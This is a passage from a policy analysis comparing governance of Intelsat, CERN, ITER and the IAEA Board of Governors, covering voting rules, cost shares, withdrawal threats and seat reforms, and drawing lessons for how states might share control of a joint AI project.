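There are two competing explanations for the loss of the American majority. The first is that the rules caused it. Without the promise of 1964, the United States could have kept its majority indefinitely, because the 17% limit protected its share and COMSAT could block the committee recommendation needed to amend the agreement on votes and costs.

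But the promise guaranteed only a conference. The treaty listed keeping the existing system permanently as one option, and it left that system in force until the members agreed on a replacement. The negotiators had hoped for a new agreement by January 1970, but reaching one took three years longer, and the United States kept control during that time.

According to the second explanation, Europe won better terms because it was becoming a serious competitor. Both sides had expected the American lead to shrink, and by 1970 European governments were trying to develop their own launcher. The prospect of competition influenced the negotiations, although Europe had not caught up when the delegates agreed on the new text. France and West Germany's first communications satellite did not reach orbit until 1974, on an American rocket, and Europe's own Ariane launcher first flew in 1979.

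The United States also had less to lose by conceding by then. It had cared most about the early choices, and it had already secured geostationary satellites and worldwide coverage in time to broadcast the 1969 moon landing. *Satellite communications* (Wasserman, 1979) traces the development of the technology itself to bargaining among governments and companies, which makes it harder to separate technology from politics.

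The most likely explanation combines the two. The 1964 promise forced the United States to reopen the question on a fixed date, and Europe's expected progress gave the United States a reason to settle it generously. Either alone might have achieved much less.

This is only partly encouraging for smaller participants in an AI project. Forethought observes that the United States depends on its allies much more for AI than it did for satellites, where it needed little from them except radio frequencies and ground stations. That should help them get better terms at the start. But a promise to renegotiate is valuable only if the weaker side expects to be stronger by then. If AI helps its owners develop better AI, the leader's advantage may grow instead, and smaller members could have to renegotiate from a weaker position.

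### What privatisation meant for poorer users

Intelsat charged a standard price for a unit of satellite capacity. This helped countries with little traffic, where each connection cost more to provide. Suppose 900 circuits across the Atlantic cost $2,000 each a year, and 100 circuits to a few African countries cost $12,000 each. Intelsat would cover its costs by charging $3,000 a year for every circuit. The African users would pay a quarter of what their circuits cost, and the Atlantic users would make up the difference.

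A competitor that served only the Atlantic could charge $2,500 and still make a profit. Such companies appeared in the 1980s. Cowhey and Aronson's *The Great Satellite Shootout* describes how Orion, a small firm with no satellites and no known customers, led the challenge to Intelsat that began in March 1983. President Reagan permitted competition with Intelsat in 1984, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988.

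Competition at first helped poorer users. Intelsat had to cut its prices to keep customers in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination extended the cuts to everyone else. In the example, if Intelsat matched the price of $2,500, the African users would save another $500 per circuit. But Intelsat would then earn $2.5 million a year and spend $3 million. Its largest owners, mostly in rich countries, would bear most of the loss.

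Those countries gradually stopped supporting the arrangement. The end of the Cold War also gave the United States less reason to win friends by providing satellite links. Wear (1995), then the organisation's general counsel, argued in *INTELSAT* that the industry no longer needed the patronage of governments. Galloway (1996) was more cautious and expected that some more collective services would need a form of organisation that markets could not provide.

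By then Intelsat had 139 member states, many of them poor, and each had a vote in the Assembly. Members could vote on the organisation's future but could not make American and European telephone companies keep buying its services. In 2000 the US Congress added pressure by passing a law that would restrict Intelsat's business in the American market if it failed to privatise. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

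A small intergovernmental organisation remained to check that the company kept serving poor and badly connected countries, and some customers there received temporary protection against price increases. They had less security than before, because the company's owners now expected a profit and nothing permanent replaced the old system of shared prices. Fibre-optic cables and rival satellites were changing prices at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much privatisation itself cost these users.

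Poorer countries had still done better under Intelsat than they would have under the AT&T network that Washington rejected in the early 1960s. They received worldwide coverage within five years of Intelsat's founding and decades of service at shared prices. They owed much of this to the American wish for influence in the developing world. That wish weakened after the Cold War, while their votes remained the same.

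## Does paying more buy control? CERN and ITER

Intelsat's first treaty gave each member votes in proportion to what it paid. CERN gives Germany and Estonia one vote each, although Germany pays about 120 times as much. ITER, the fusion project in southern France, mixes the two approaches. Any of its seven members can veto the largest decisions, while votes on most other matters depend on contributions. Large payers have repeatedly tried to pay less or to get more for their money, and these disputes are better evidence of the value of an equal vote than the treaties are.

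### CERN's equal votes

Each member state sends up to two delegates to the CERN Council, which approves research programmes, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), a simple majority of the states voting decides most questions, but adopting a budget requires two-thirds of them. A new accelerator programme or a new scale of contributions requires two-thirds of all members, currently 17 of 25. A single state can block the admission of a new member or an amendment to the Convention.

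Contributions to CERN follow national income, averaged over three years. The Council can reduce a state's contribution in special circumstances, such as low income per head. It can also cap any state's share of a programme's cost. The Convention doesn't specify the cap, but once the Council has set it, any state taking part in the programme can veto a change. Small states therefore can't outvote a large payer to raise its maximum share, and the large payer can't lower it without their consent.

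CERN lists these payments for 2026:

| State | Share of members' contributions | Payment (million Swiss francs) | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.4% | 251.9 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 15.1% | 185.7 | 1 |
| France | 13.0% | 159.7 | 1 |
| Italy | 9.6% | 118.8 | 1 |
| Serbia | 0.32% | 3.9 | 1 |
| Slovenia | 0.27% | 3.4 | 1 |
| Estonia | 0.17% | 2.1 | 1 |
| India (associate member) | none | 18.9 | 0 |

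India is one of ten associate members, which pay much less than full membership would cost them. Their representatives can attend most meetings of CERN's Finance Committee but can't vote. India pays more than 11 of the full members do, so voting rights at CERN depend on legal status rather than on how much a state pays. Associates are still better off than outsiders because they hear the discussion and their companies can compete for some contracts.

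### A second count, by money

The Finance Committee, in which every full member also has one vote, makes recommendations to the Council. Under its terms of reference (CERN, 2022), the most important recommendations must pass two counts. A budget needs the support of two-thirds of the states voting, and the supporting states must also provide 70% of the contributions of all members present. An abstention counts as a vote against in the second count.

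If all 25 members attend, Germany can't block a budget alone, but it can with Britain, because together they pay 35.5% of the money. Germany and Italy can also block one, though they clear the threshold by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Britain and France fall just short and would need a third state. Any nine members can also block a budget, however little they pay, and the nine smallest payers contribute only 5.8% of the money. Small states can therefore stop a budget that serves only the rich members, but they can't commit those members' money against their will.

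The Council could in theory ignore the committee, but it had never done so, according to CERN's *Draft Council Resolution on an Additional Double Majority Procedure*, which it considered in June 2002. The draft required support from states that together paid 51% of contributions for most of the committee's other decisions, though not for the award of contracts. One reason it gave was that CERN expected more members. Germany, Britain, France and Italy now pay 58%, so the other 21 states can't pass such a recommendation without at least one of them.

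Under the draft, the 51% rule would have expired when CERN finished building its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The LHC started up in 2008, but the rule still applied to CERN's *Annual Progress Report* (2026) in June 2026. The Council itself needed only a simple majority of states to approve the report.

### Britain considers leaving

Large contributors could put pressure on CERN before the 70% rule existed. In 1984 the British government asked a group led by the molecular biologist John Kendrew whether Britain should remain a member. The subscription came out of the same budget as much of Britain's other science, so spending on CERN left less for fields such as chemistry and engineering.

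The group reported in June 1985 and advised Britain to stay in CERN beyond 1989 only at a significantly lower cost, according to Hansard (1985), the record of parliamentary debates. It also argued that CERN could manage with a quarter less money. The physicist Christopher Llewellyn Smith, who had been the group's scientific adviser, told Physics Today that CERN could not do so and remain a world-class laboratory.

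Hansard (1985) records that by December a British minister had discussed the matter with nine of his counterparts in the 13 member states. The Scientist's *Funding Crisis Forces Britain Closer to Pulling Out of CERN* later reported a private letter in which official advisers told the education secretary that they "would have no option" but to recommend withdrawal eventually unless the subscription fell substantially.

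The other members agreed to an outside review of CERN's management. In 1987 the review's interim report called for freezing long-term appointments and cutting 500 of CERN's 3,500 staff. Britain had wanted savings, but Turney pointed out in *Report Critical of CERN Fails to Identify Savings* that paying off staff would cost more in the short term.

Britain stayed in CERN. *Christopher Llewellyn Smith* (Riordan, 2010) records the physicist's account of the cabinet meeting that decided this. He says ministers called CERN a waste of money because they thought Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, wanted to hear it, but she overruled them. This is one man's recollection decades later, and he doesn't appear to have been at the meeting. If his account is right, the threat to leave was weaker than it looked, but the other governments had no way of knowing that.

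### The price of approving the LHC

In June 1994 CERN's Council asked its 19 members to vote on building the LHC. Seventeen voted in favour, although five of them still had to confirm their votes with their governments (CERN, 1994). The Convention required 13 votes, so the 12 firm votes needed only one confirmation. But Germany and Britain said they were not ready to vote, and the Council left its session open instead of approving the LHC without them.

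A British minister said the delay arose because Germany and Britain wanted a special contribution from France and Switzerland, whose border runs through the CERN site (Hansard, 1994). Germany and Britain demanded that the two hosts pay 10% of the LHC's cost on top of their normal dues, according to Down To Earth's *Breaks in particle accelerator* (1994). Germany argued that the hosts gained more from CERN than other members did.

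The Council approved the LHC by consensus that December. Europhysics News (1995) reported that France and Switzerland promised about 200 million Swiss francs extra, nearly 8% of the 2.6 billion francs that CERN later expected to spend on the LHC. The Council also held Germany's contribution, which had been reduced since reunification, at 22.5% of the budget until the end of 1998.

All members also agreed to freeze their contributions for three years, then raise them by only 1% a year while planning for 2% inflation. To fit this budget, CERN would build the LHC in two stages and reach full energy in 2008, unless outsiders gave enough money to do it sooner. The announcement, CERN (1994), also introduced the 70% rule. A CERN draft had set the figure at two-thirds and mentioned an earlier resolution on the subject, so large contributors had been seeking this protection for some time.

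Germany and Britain had two of the 19 votes and got most of what they wanted. The smaller members also did fairly well. Greece, for example, got the collider it had voted for, and both the freeze and the hosts' money reduced its bill. France, Switzerland and the laboratory bore the cost. This was unequal influence, but it is hard to call capture, because the Council still built the collider that served CERN's stated purpose.

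A state could also win a concession by falling behind on its payments. Spain owed 148 million francs for 1992 and 1993. It agreed to repay the debt with interest, and the Council reduced Spain's dues by 40% in 1994 and by smaller amounts until 1998.

### Germany's budget cut

Germany asked for another reduction in August 1996. It threatened to leave CERN and rejoin on different terms, according to Physics Today's *CERN Council Decides to Build LHC Now—and Pay for It Later* (1997). A German delegate said afterwards that his government had only wanted to change its status. In October, Times Higher Education reported that Germany called its position non-negotiable and that many delegates thought it was really trying to meet the conditions for joining the euro.

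The other members refused to give Germany a special discount and insisted that any cut apply to everyone. Britain and a few others then joined Germany in asking for a deep cut. In December the Council reduced all contributions by 7.5% for 1997, 8.5% for the next three years and 9.3% after that, compared with the levels it had planned in 1994. CERN's announcement attributed the original request only to "a CERN Member State" (CERN, 1996).

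Germany and Britain together paid more than a third of the budget, so they could have blocked it under the 70% rule. Llewellyn Smith, by then CERN's Director-General, gave a more practical reason for compromise: "outvoting them wouldn't lead to a stable solution". Under the Convention, a member can give notice and leave at the end of the following financial year, so even if the other members had won the vote, they could have lost the two countries' contributions.

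By insisting on equal treatment, the smaller members avoided subsidising Germany, but the laboratory lost more than four times as much money as it would have if only Germany had received the discount. Suppose CERN's budget was 100 and Germany paid 22.5 of it. A 7.5% discount for Germany alone would have cost the laboratory about 1.7, whereas the same discount for everyone cost it 7.5.

CERN protected the LHC's funds and saved money elsewhere. It cut salaries by 2.5% in return for extra leave, closed two experimental facilities, and planned to spread payments for the LHC until 2008, taking out bank loans if necessary. A Dutch delegate warned that the plan left nothing in reserve. When the LHC ran over budget in 2001, Physics Today reported that CERN's staff had called the earlier settlement draconian.

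Money from non-members allowed CERN to drop the two-stage plan. The United States promised about $530 million, most of it for equipment from American laboratories and companies, and received observer status. It could discuss the LHC with the members but had no vote on the Council. Washington accepted these terms partly because it had no comparable machine. Congress had cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a larger accelerator, in 1993.

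That cancellation shows what smaller participants risk in a project run by one state. The Japanese physicist Takahiko Kondo told Physics Today that the cancellation had been a nightmare for him. Foreign scientists who had planned their careers around the American machine had no say in Congress's decision. At CERN, Germany could hold down the budget, but its parliament could not close the laboratory.

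### The next collider

CERN now wants to build a much larger machine, the Future Circular Collider, at an estimated cost of €16 billion. In 2024 Germany said that it could not afford its expected share of €4 billion to €5 billion, according to Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe's nuclear research organisation*. Three other members said they were undecided.

In December 2025 private donors pledged about $1 billion towards the collider. They included the Breakthrough Prize Foundation and a fund belonging to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife Wendy. The Convention gives donors no seat or vote, and it permits gifts only if any conditions attached are consistent with CERN's purposes.

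The pledges cover only about 5% of the cost, or roughly a fifth of what CERN expected from Germany. But the donors offered the money specifically for the collider, before the Council had approved it. A member that preferred a cheaper machine would now have to argue for turning the money down. This gives the donors some influence over the choice, although far less than a large member has when it refuses to pay.

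### Who gets the contracts

Governments often expect a *fair return*, meaning that their companies should receive contracts in proportion to what they pay in. If a country provides 20% of the budget and its companies win 12% of the contracts by value, its return is 0.6. CERN calls a country "poorly balanced" when this ratio is too low. CERN mostly buys from the cheapest qualified bidder, but a company from a poorly balanced country can sometimes win by matching the lowest price.

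CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* classifies 18 of the 25 members as poorly balanced for supply contracts from March 2026 to February 2027, including Germany and Britain, the two largest payers. The hosts, France and Switzerland, are well balanced, which gives some support to Germany's 1994 complaint that hosts gain more. Italy, Spain, the Czech Republic, Bulgaria and Estonia are also well balanced, so a country doesn't have to be a host or a large payer to do well.

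The classification covers only supplies, and it doesn't count what a state's scientists learn at CERN or what its companies later earn from skills they acquired there. Still, most members tolerate a poor return, so CERN can buy much of its equipment on price and quality. This stretches a budget that members are reluctant to increase.

### Seven vetoes at ITER

ITER's members were less willing to leave contracts to competition. The EU, which takes part through its atomic energy community, Euratom, pays about 45% of the construction cost. China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States pay about 9% each.

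The founding agreement, ITER (2006), requires unanimity to appoint the director-general, set the total budget, change the cost shares, decide the main management structure, or admit a new member. On these matters India has as much formal power as the EU. On other matters, such as the annual budget within the agreed total, members try to reach consensus and, if they fail, vote with weights that reflect their contributions. The EU, as host, must also agree to decisions about safety and licensing.

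The agreement leaves the threshold for weighted votes to the Council's own rules, and a small change in it matters a great deal. Suppose the EU has five votes and each of the other six members has one. The voting power index used earlier for Intelsat gives these figures:

| Decision rule | EU | Each other member |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 14% | 14% |
| Two-thirds of votes | 41% | 10% |
| Simple majority of votes | 84% | 3% |

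With a simple majority, the EU would need only one partner to win a vote, while the other six members could win without it only if they all agreed. The two-thirds rule would give every member a share of power close to its share of the costs.

Smaller European states have no vote of their own at ITER. At CERN, Portugal can join other members to outvote Germany, but at ITER it has to settle its differences with Germany inside the EU first. Switzerland's position was even weaker. It took part through an association with Euratom and lost its place in the European contribution in 2021 after a dispute with the EU that had nothing to do with fusion.

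Russia has remained a full member of ITER despite invading Ukraine in 2022. The ITER agreement has no procedure for expelling a member, and Russia could veto an amendment that created one. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024, and Russia had no vote on the decision because it had never been a CERN member. Full membership protected Russia at ITER better than a cooperation agreement did at CERN, although Russia also makes parts that ITER would have struggled to replace.

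### Why members pay in parts

ITER's members provide roughly nine-tenths of their construction contributions in kind, as parts, equipment or work rather than money. Each member has a domestic agency that orders the parts, usually from that member's own companies. Governments wanted their industries to learn how to build fusion reactors, and legislatures find it easier to approve spending at home than a payment to ITER's office in France.

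Members therefore divided up even components that one supplier could have made. Europe and Japan both make the large D-shaped magnets that surround the reactor. Six of the seven members made superconducting cable for these magnets. South Korea and Europe each build sections of the steel vessel that will hold the hot gas.

In-kind contributions also make a design difficult to change. ITER credits each part at a value the members agreed in advance, whatever it eventually costs to make. Suppose a new bracket would save the project €50 million overall but add €10 million to the cost of a Korean part. South Korea would pay the extra €10 million and receive little of the saving. Its agency would have good reason to object, and the project couldn't move the work to a Japanese company on its own, because reallocating work requires the consent of the members concerned.

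With a central budget, ITER could solve this problem by paying South Korea €10 million and keeping the other €40 million. For years it had no adequate fund for such payments. Its director-general was responsible for a machine whose parts came from seven agencies that answered to seven governments.

### The contest over the site

By December 2003 the members had to choose between Cadarache in southern France and Rokkasho in northern Japan. The United States and South Korea supported Japan, while China and Russia supported France. None of them could outvote the others, because the project needed everyone's money. The dispute lasted until June 2005, when Japan accepted the French site at a meeting in Moscow.

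Japan received favourable terms in return. It would pay about a tenth of the cost but receive about a fifth of the staff posts, and the EU would transfer some of its industrial contracts to Japanese companies. The EU also promised to support a Japanese candidate for director-general and to pay half the cost of a joint research programme based largely in Japan. ITER's first two directors-general were Japanese.

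These terms went well beyond an ordinary fair return. Under the founding agreement, signed the following year, the allocation of staff posts should take account of members' contributions, but Japan had already secured about twice the share its contribution would justify. It had the leverage to do so because it had a credible site and the support of two other members. South Korea also supported the losing site but received no comparable compensation.

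### The American exit and return

The United States helped design ITER but left in 1998, when Congress refused to keep paying. The remaining partners designed a smaller machine, meant to cost about half as much. The United States rejoined in 2003, after others had done much of the work, and got the same vetoes and 9% share as China and South Korea.

Under ITER's founding agreement, no member could withdraw in the first ten years, and one that withdraws later still owes its full share of the construction cost. The EU, as host, can't withdraw at all. On paper, these rules protect the smaller partners much better than CERN's do.

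But no treaty can force a legislature to pay on time. In December 2007, two months after the ITER agreement took effect, Congress cut the American contribution for the year from a planned $160 million to $10.7 million. The United States kept its seat and its vetoes, and it could delay the project without leaving.

### What the vetoes cost

The agreement requires an independent assessment of ITER's management every two years. The 2013 assessment, led by the American laboratory manager William Madia, criticised slow decisions and a weak project culture. It urged the Council to replace the director-general sooner than planned and reduce the number of senior managers.

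Bernard Bigot, a French science administrator, took over ITER in 2015. He set up a board of the central managers and the heads of the domestic agencies, and the members created a reserve fund to pay for design changes. These reforms directly addressed the problem of the Korean bracket, but they came more than eight years after the founding agreement.

In 2006 ITER's members expected to spend about €5 billion and start the machine in 2016. Under the plan ITER presented in July 2024, research begins in 2034 and full operation with fusion fuel in 2039. The plan also added about €5 billion to a cost that was already several times the original estimate. Nobody knows the exact total, because members don't report what their parts actually cost. In 2018 the US Department of Energy put the total at $65 billion, while ITER's managers put it at about $22 billion.

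The members' vetoes and in-kind contributions can't explain all of this. Nobody had built a fusion reactor of this size before. The pandemic closed factories, engineers found defects in some vessel sections and cooling pipes, and the French nuclear regulator stopped part of the assembly in 2022. CERN also missed its target for the LHC, by about three years, but it had four decades of experience with accelerators. ITER's structure probably made ordinary engineering problems slower and more expensive to solve, but it is unclear by how much.

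ITER's members may also consider some of the extra cost worthwhile. If South Korea's main aim was to train its companies to build reactor vessels, buying from a single cheaper supplier in Italy would not have achieved it. Without a shared body, South Korea would have had no reactor of this size to work on, and it would probably have been a subcontractor at best in a project run by one state. ITER has protected South Korea's interests as an industrial partner well, but it has poorly protected its investment in a working machine, which South Korea is still waiting for.

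### What is different about AI

CERN's members have mostly argued about money because CERN had little else they could take. Its Convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results. If Germany left, its physicists could still read every paper about the Higgs boson. No member could keep the discovery for itself, sell it, or use it against another member. CERN also produced the World Wide Web, its one invention of enormous commercial value, but gave the software away in 1993, before most governments had noticed it.

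An advanced AI model would be different, because its owners could sell access to it, refuse access to rivals and use it for military purposes. Members would therefore have much stronger reasons to fight over who controls it. Equal voting survived CERN's disputes over an 8% budget cut, but it might not survive a dispute over the model. They might also pay more willingly than CERN's members do, because they would expect something valuable in return.

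The largest member of an AI body would also have a better outside option than Germany has at CERN. Germany pays a fifth of CERN's budget and has no comparable accelerator at home, so it gained more by pressing for a discount than it would have by leaving. CERN has never had to keep a member that could carry on alone, as the United States could in AI.

ITER may be a closer model for a joint AI project than CERN, because its members want industrial knowledge as well as scientific results. They insisted on making their own parts even though commercial fusion power was decades away. Chipmakers and cloud companies could profit from AI much sooner, so their governments would probably press at least as hard for guaranteed contracts. A joint project that agreed to every government's demands could end up with data centres in seven countries, each with different equipment, while a private competitor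 built a single large data centre.

Both treaties also let members withhold information or technology in some cases, which matters little for physics but could matter a great deal for AI. Under CERN's Convention, no member has to share information if it considers that doing so would harm its security. ITER's members don't have to transfer material, equipment or technology if doing so would break their own export-control laws. If an AI treaty copied either clause, a leading state could withhold its best model from the other members without breaking the treaty or losing a vote.

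## Can founders' privileges be undone? The IAEA's Board of Governors

Governments founded CERN and ITER to build machines, but they founded the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, partly to check on one another. A member with little influence over the agency may therefore still have to open its nuclear plants to inspectors. The states that drafted the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, gave themselves nearly half of the seats on its first governing Board. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) uses the agency's archives to follow seventy years of attempts to share those seats more widely. Other members won a large reform in 1973 but have won little since.

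### The Board and the General Conference

The IAEA has two governing bodies. Every member state has one vote in the General Conference, which normally meets once a year. The Board of Governors has 35 members, also with one vote each, and meets at least five times a year. It approves inspection agreements, decides whether a state has broken one, and appoints the Director General with the Conference's approval.

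The Board legally answers to the Conference. But Fyhr (2024) argues in *Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development* that the Board is far more important in practice, because the Conference rarely meets and mostly takes decisions that the Board has prepared. The Board decides most questions by simple majority, but the budget needs two-thirds. Members usually seek consensus, though they have voted more often in recent years.

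Thirteen Board members hold *designated seats*. Each year the outgoing Board gives these seats to the states it considers most advanced in nuclear technology, both worldwide and in each region, and it mostly chooses states that are already on the Board. The General Conference elects the other 22 members by region for two-year terms, and they can't stand for immediate re-election.

To change the number of seats, members have to amend the Statute. Two-thirds of the states voting at the General Conference must approve the amendment. Then two-thirds of all member states must formally accept it, which may require a vote in each country's parliament. At this second step, doing nothing has the same effect as refusing.

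### Seats for the advanced and for suppliers

In 1955 the United States circulated a draft Statute with a 16-member Board. Ten seats would go to the states that contributed the most technical help or nuclear material, and the General Conference would elect the other six members. Twelve states met in Washington the next year to revise the draft.

India's delegate warned that a few industrial countries would probably dominate the Board, producing "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" the world had known. Burma feared a monopoly, and Egypt wanted proof from any country that claimed to be advanced.

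Belgium's delegate, replying on behalf of the uranium producers, argued that there would be no agency without them, so they should have seats "as a right accruing to them as producers". A body that depends on voluntary supplies has to offer its suppliers something. But most of Belgium's uranium came from the Congo, then a Belgian colony, and the Congolese had no say in the matter.

The twelve states settled on a Board of 23. Ten designated seats went to the most advanced states, three went to uranium producers and a provider of technical assistance, and the General Conference elected ten members. This gave the smaller states a larger share of seats than the American draft had. Even so, eleven of the twelve drafting states held designated seats on the first Board. Belgium, the twelfth, was one of four uranium producers that the Statute named as eligible for a rotating seat.

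India took the designated seat for South Asia. By 1969 its delegate welcomed the view that regional balance had to be combined with continuous participation by the most advanced states. India may have changed its mind for good reasons, but it had also become one of the states the arrangement favoured.

### An unwritten promise to Africa

The Statute put Africa and the Middle East in a single region and guaranteed it one elected seat. At the conference that approved the Statute in 1956, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria proposed guaranteeing it two. According to a South African delegate's later account, the vote was a tie, so the proposal failed.

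The same delegate said that the Washington negotiators had already reached an understanding about the three "floating" elected seats, which belonged to no region. One was supposed to go to Africa and the Middle East and two to Latin America. Nobody wrote this down, and some governments said they had never agreed to it.

At the first election, in 1957, Egypt won the region's guaranteed seat. Morocco stood for one of the three floating seats but lost to Guatemala, Peru and Turkey. Latin America therefore received what the understanding had promised, but Africa did not.

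In 1961 the General Conference approved two more elected seats and reserved three for Africa and the Middle East. At the same meeting it again elected no African country to the Board, although one was standing for election. India's delegate called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly" and blamed "an almost habitual majority". The Conference passed over the African candidates again in 1962.

Britain had meanwhile suggested, as a stopgap, that two African states attend the Board with all the rights of members except a vote. Some governors objected to what they called second-class membership, but none voted against the proposal. Ghana and Tunisia took these places after the 1962 Conference. The amendment took effect in February 1963, and that autumn Congo, Morocco and Iran filled the region's three reserved seats.

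Every state has an equal vote in the General Conference, but this didn't protect the African states, because there were too few of them in those years and they couldn't persuade enough others to vote for their candidates. The reserved seats worked at the first election after they came into force because African states no longer depended on other regions' goodwill to win them.

### The reform of 1973

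The founders' position changed most after the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons that joined the treaty promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. At a UN conference that year, these states asked for more Board seats for developing countries.

Mayhew counts eight competing proposals by February 1970. Pakistan suggested that if anyone had permanent seats, only the states with nuclear weapons could claim them. Belgium wanted the criteria to include how much nuclear power a country generated. The Soviet Union preferred a smaller Board and warned that upsetting the original balance might discourage states from joining the NPT. A plan that began as an Italian proposal won by 54 votes to 9 and took effect in June 1973.

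The reform abolished the seats for uranium producers and providers of technical assistance, including the one Belgium had claimed as of right. It also made Africa and the Middle East separate regions and nearly doubled the number of elected seats. Designated members had held 13 of the original 23 seats, enough to win any ordinary vote if they agreed, but after the reform they held 12 of 34.

| Year | Designated seats | Elected seats | Total | Member states | Share of members on the Board |
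|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 60 | 38% |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 75 | 33% |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 103 | 33% |
| 2026 | 13 | 22 | 35 | 182 | 19% |
| 1999 amendment, if it applied in 2026 | 18 | 25 | 43 | 182 | 24% |

The designated members could still block a budget together, since 12 votes against are enough to defeat one if every member votes. But in practice they rarely agree, because they include the United States, Russia and India. West Germany and Italy also gained designated seats, so the reform did more to redistribute privileges among rich countries than the total suggests.

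The reform came when the nuclear powers wanted other states to sign the NPT and accept inspections, which gave those states bargaining power. That probably mattered more than the fairness of their case, which had been much the same in 1956.

A designated seat is not quite permanent either. In 1977 the Board stopped designating South Africa, then under apartheid, as the most advanced state in Africa and chose Egypt instead. This required no amendment to the Statute, which specifies only how advanced a designated member must be and leaves the Board to decide who qualifies.

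### An amendment that has waited since 1999

Also in 1977, five African and Asian states asked for more elected seats. Africa had 25 of the IAEA's 109 members, or 23%, but only 15% of the Board's seats. States in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia waited more than nine years on average between terms, while states elsewhere waited less than six.

The United States answered that seats should also reflect technological progress and financial support. The delegate of Niger, an African uranium producer, thought it absurd that the regions with the main producers should have no means of being heard. Belgium had made a similar argument in 1956.

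The Conference asked for more consultations almost every year. Supporters of expansion said the Board no longer resembled the membership. In a paper for a working group in the mid-1980s, the United States objected that a Board of 44 would cost more and find it harder to agree. That is a reasonable concern for a body that may have to act quickly when a state turns inspectors away. In 1988 another working group compared six ways of dividing the seats, including by population, nuclear power and financial contribution, and concluded that no single measure would be adequate.

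When China joined the IAEA in 1984, the Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to create another designated seat. China sat on the Board from that year, although the amendment took another five years to come into effect. African states had been asking for more elected seats for seven years by then.

In 1999 the General Conference finally approved an amendment to expand the Board to 43 seats. It would add three elected seats and five designated ones, raising designated members' share of seats from 37% to 42%. The change that smaller members have been waiting for would therefore make the Board slightly more representative of the membership, but it would also give the most advanced states a larger share of the seats.

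The amendment is still not in force. By 2025, 68 states had accepted it, out of the 120 needed. The number needed rises as the IAEA gains members. It was 96 in 2007 and is 122 today, with 182 members. Only eight states accepted the amendment between 2017 and 2025. At that rate, the remaining acceptances would take about half a century, even if no new country joined.

Mayhew finds that developing countries have generally pressed for a larger Board, while developed ones have resisted or delayed it. But this resistance can't fully explain the shortage of acceptances. Only about 30 countries run nuclear power stations, so most of the 112 states that had not accepted the amendment by 2025 must be smaller participants. Each would have to find time for the amendment in its own parliament, for a slightly better chance of an occasional seat. Intelsat's members had to discuss new terms by a fixed date,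 but the IAEA's members have no deadline for finishing this reform.

### States that belong to no region

The 1999 amendment also cannot take effect until the Board adopts a list assigning every member state to a region and the General Conference confirms it. Each step needs 90% of the votes. If every member voted, four states could block the list on the Board and 19 could block it at the Conference.

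The main reason is that Arab members refused to accept Israel in the group for the Middle East and South Asia before a lasting peace in the region. The 90% rule protects them from being outvoted on this, but it also lets them and others block extra seats for Africa.

Without such a list, each regional group decides whom to admit and can refuse any state. Elected seats belong to regions, so a state outside every group can't win one, no matter how long it has been an IAEA member or how much it contributes. There were 17 such states in 2023 and 12 in September 2026.

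Kazakhstan, one of the 17, produces about two-fifths of the world's uranium and hosts a reserve of nuclear fuel for the IAEA, so by Belgium's reasoning it had one of the best claims to a seat. In the IAEA's *Non-paper on Kazakhstan’s application to Far East Regional Group*, Kazakhstan instead based its case on the equality of all member states under the Statute. It had told the General Conference in 2021 that it had been trying to join a group for 30 years.

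Shortly before the 2025 Conference, Kazakhstan announced that it would stand for a Far East seat anyway. The group had apparently expected to give the seat to the Philippines, and some members feared that the contest would disrupt the whole meeting. After negotiating on the conference floor, the parties agreed that Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan would join the Far East group unless a member objected before November. The Philippines won a seat that September (IAEA, 2025).

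Kazakhstan joined the group in November. According to Mayhew, it had asked for its case to be decided separately from Kyrgyzstan's, possibly so that any state opposing it would have to object openly. Kyrgyzstan seems not to have joined, since it is not among the eight members listed in the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Achieves a Significant Diplomatic Breakthrough in the IAEA* (2025).

A single credible threat to spoil an election achieved more for Kazakhstan than decades of appeals to equality had. Palau or Tonga would find this harder to repeat, because other governments have less reason to want them on the Board.

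### Pressure on governors

Small states elected to the Board can vote, but their governments may not feel free to vote as they wish. Rauf (2024), in *Is the IAEA Board up to the job*, describes private pressure by unnamed powerful states. Rauf joined the IAEA in 2002 to head its work on verification and security policy. He says one country recalled and dismissed its ambassador, who was chairing the Board, after its delegation abstained on an inspection case.

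In another case, the Board had to decide whether to approve an inspection agreement for a state outside the NPT that was receiving favourable nuclear cooperation. Several ambassadors told Rauf that their careers would end if they voted against it. The description fits India, whose agreement the Board approved in 2008.

This is one former official's recollection in an opinion article, and he gives no names that others could check. But it is consistent with the evidence on aid and loans to temporary members of the UN Security Council. It also suggests that members can't judge the value of a larger Board by counting seats, because adding eight governors would give smaller states more votes but also give powerful states more governors to lobby.

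### Different duties for different members

The NPT recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers because they had tested a weapon before 1967. All other parties must accept inspection of all their nuclear material. According to Rauf, 182 of these 186 states have such inspection arrangements in force.

The five nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily. Each gives the IAEA a list that includes only civilian facilities, and the IAEA chooses which to visit, if any. If South Korea and the United States built identical reactors, South Korea would have to account for all the fuel and admit inspectors. The United States could decide whether to list its reactor, and even if it did, the IAEA might not spend money on inspecting it.

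The difference has a technical reason. Inspectors look for signs that a state is secretly making a bomb, which is unnecessary in a country already known to have bombs, such as the United States. But inspections take up companies' time and may expose commercial secrets. West Germany and Japan complained about this in the 1960s, and partly in response, the United States and Britain offered to open some of their plants to inspection.

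In return for accepting stricter duties, other states kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. More than fifty years later, all five still have nuclear weapons, and no inspector checks whether they are keeping their promise.

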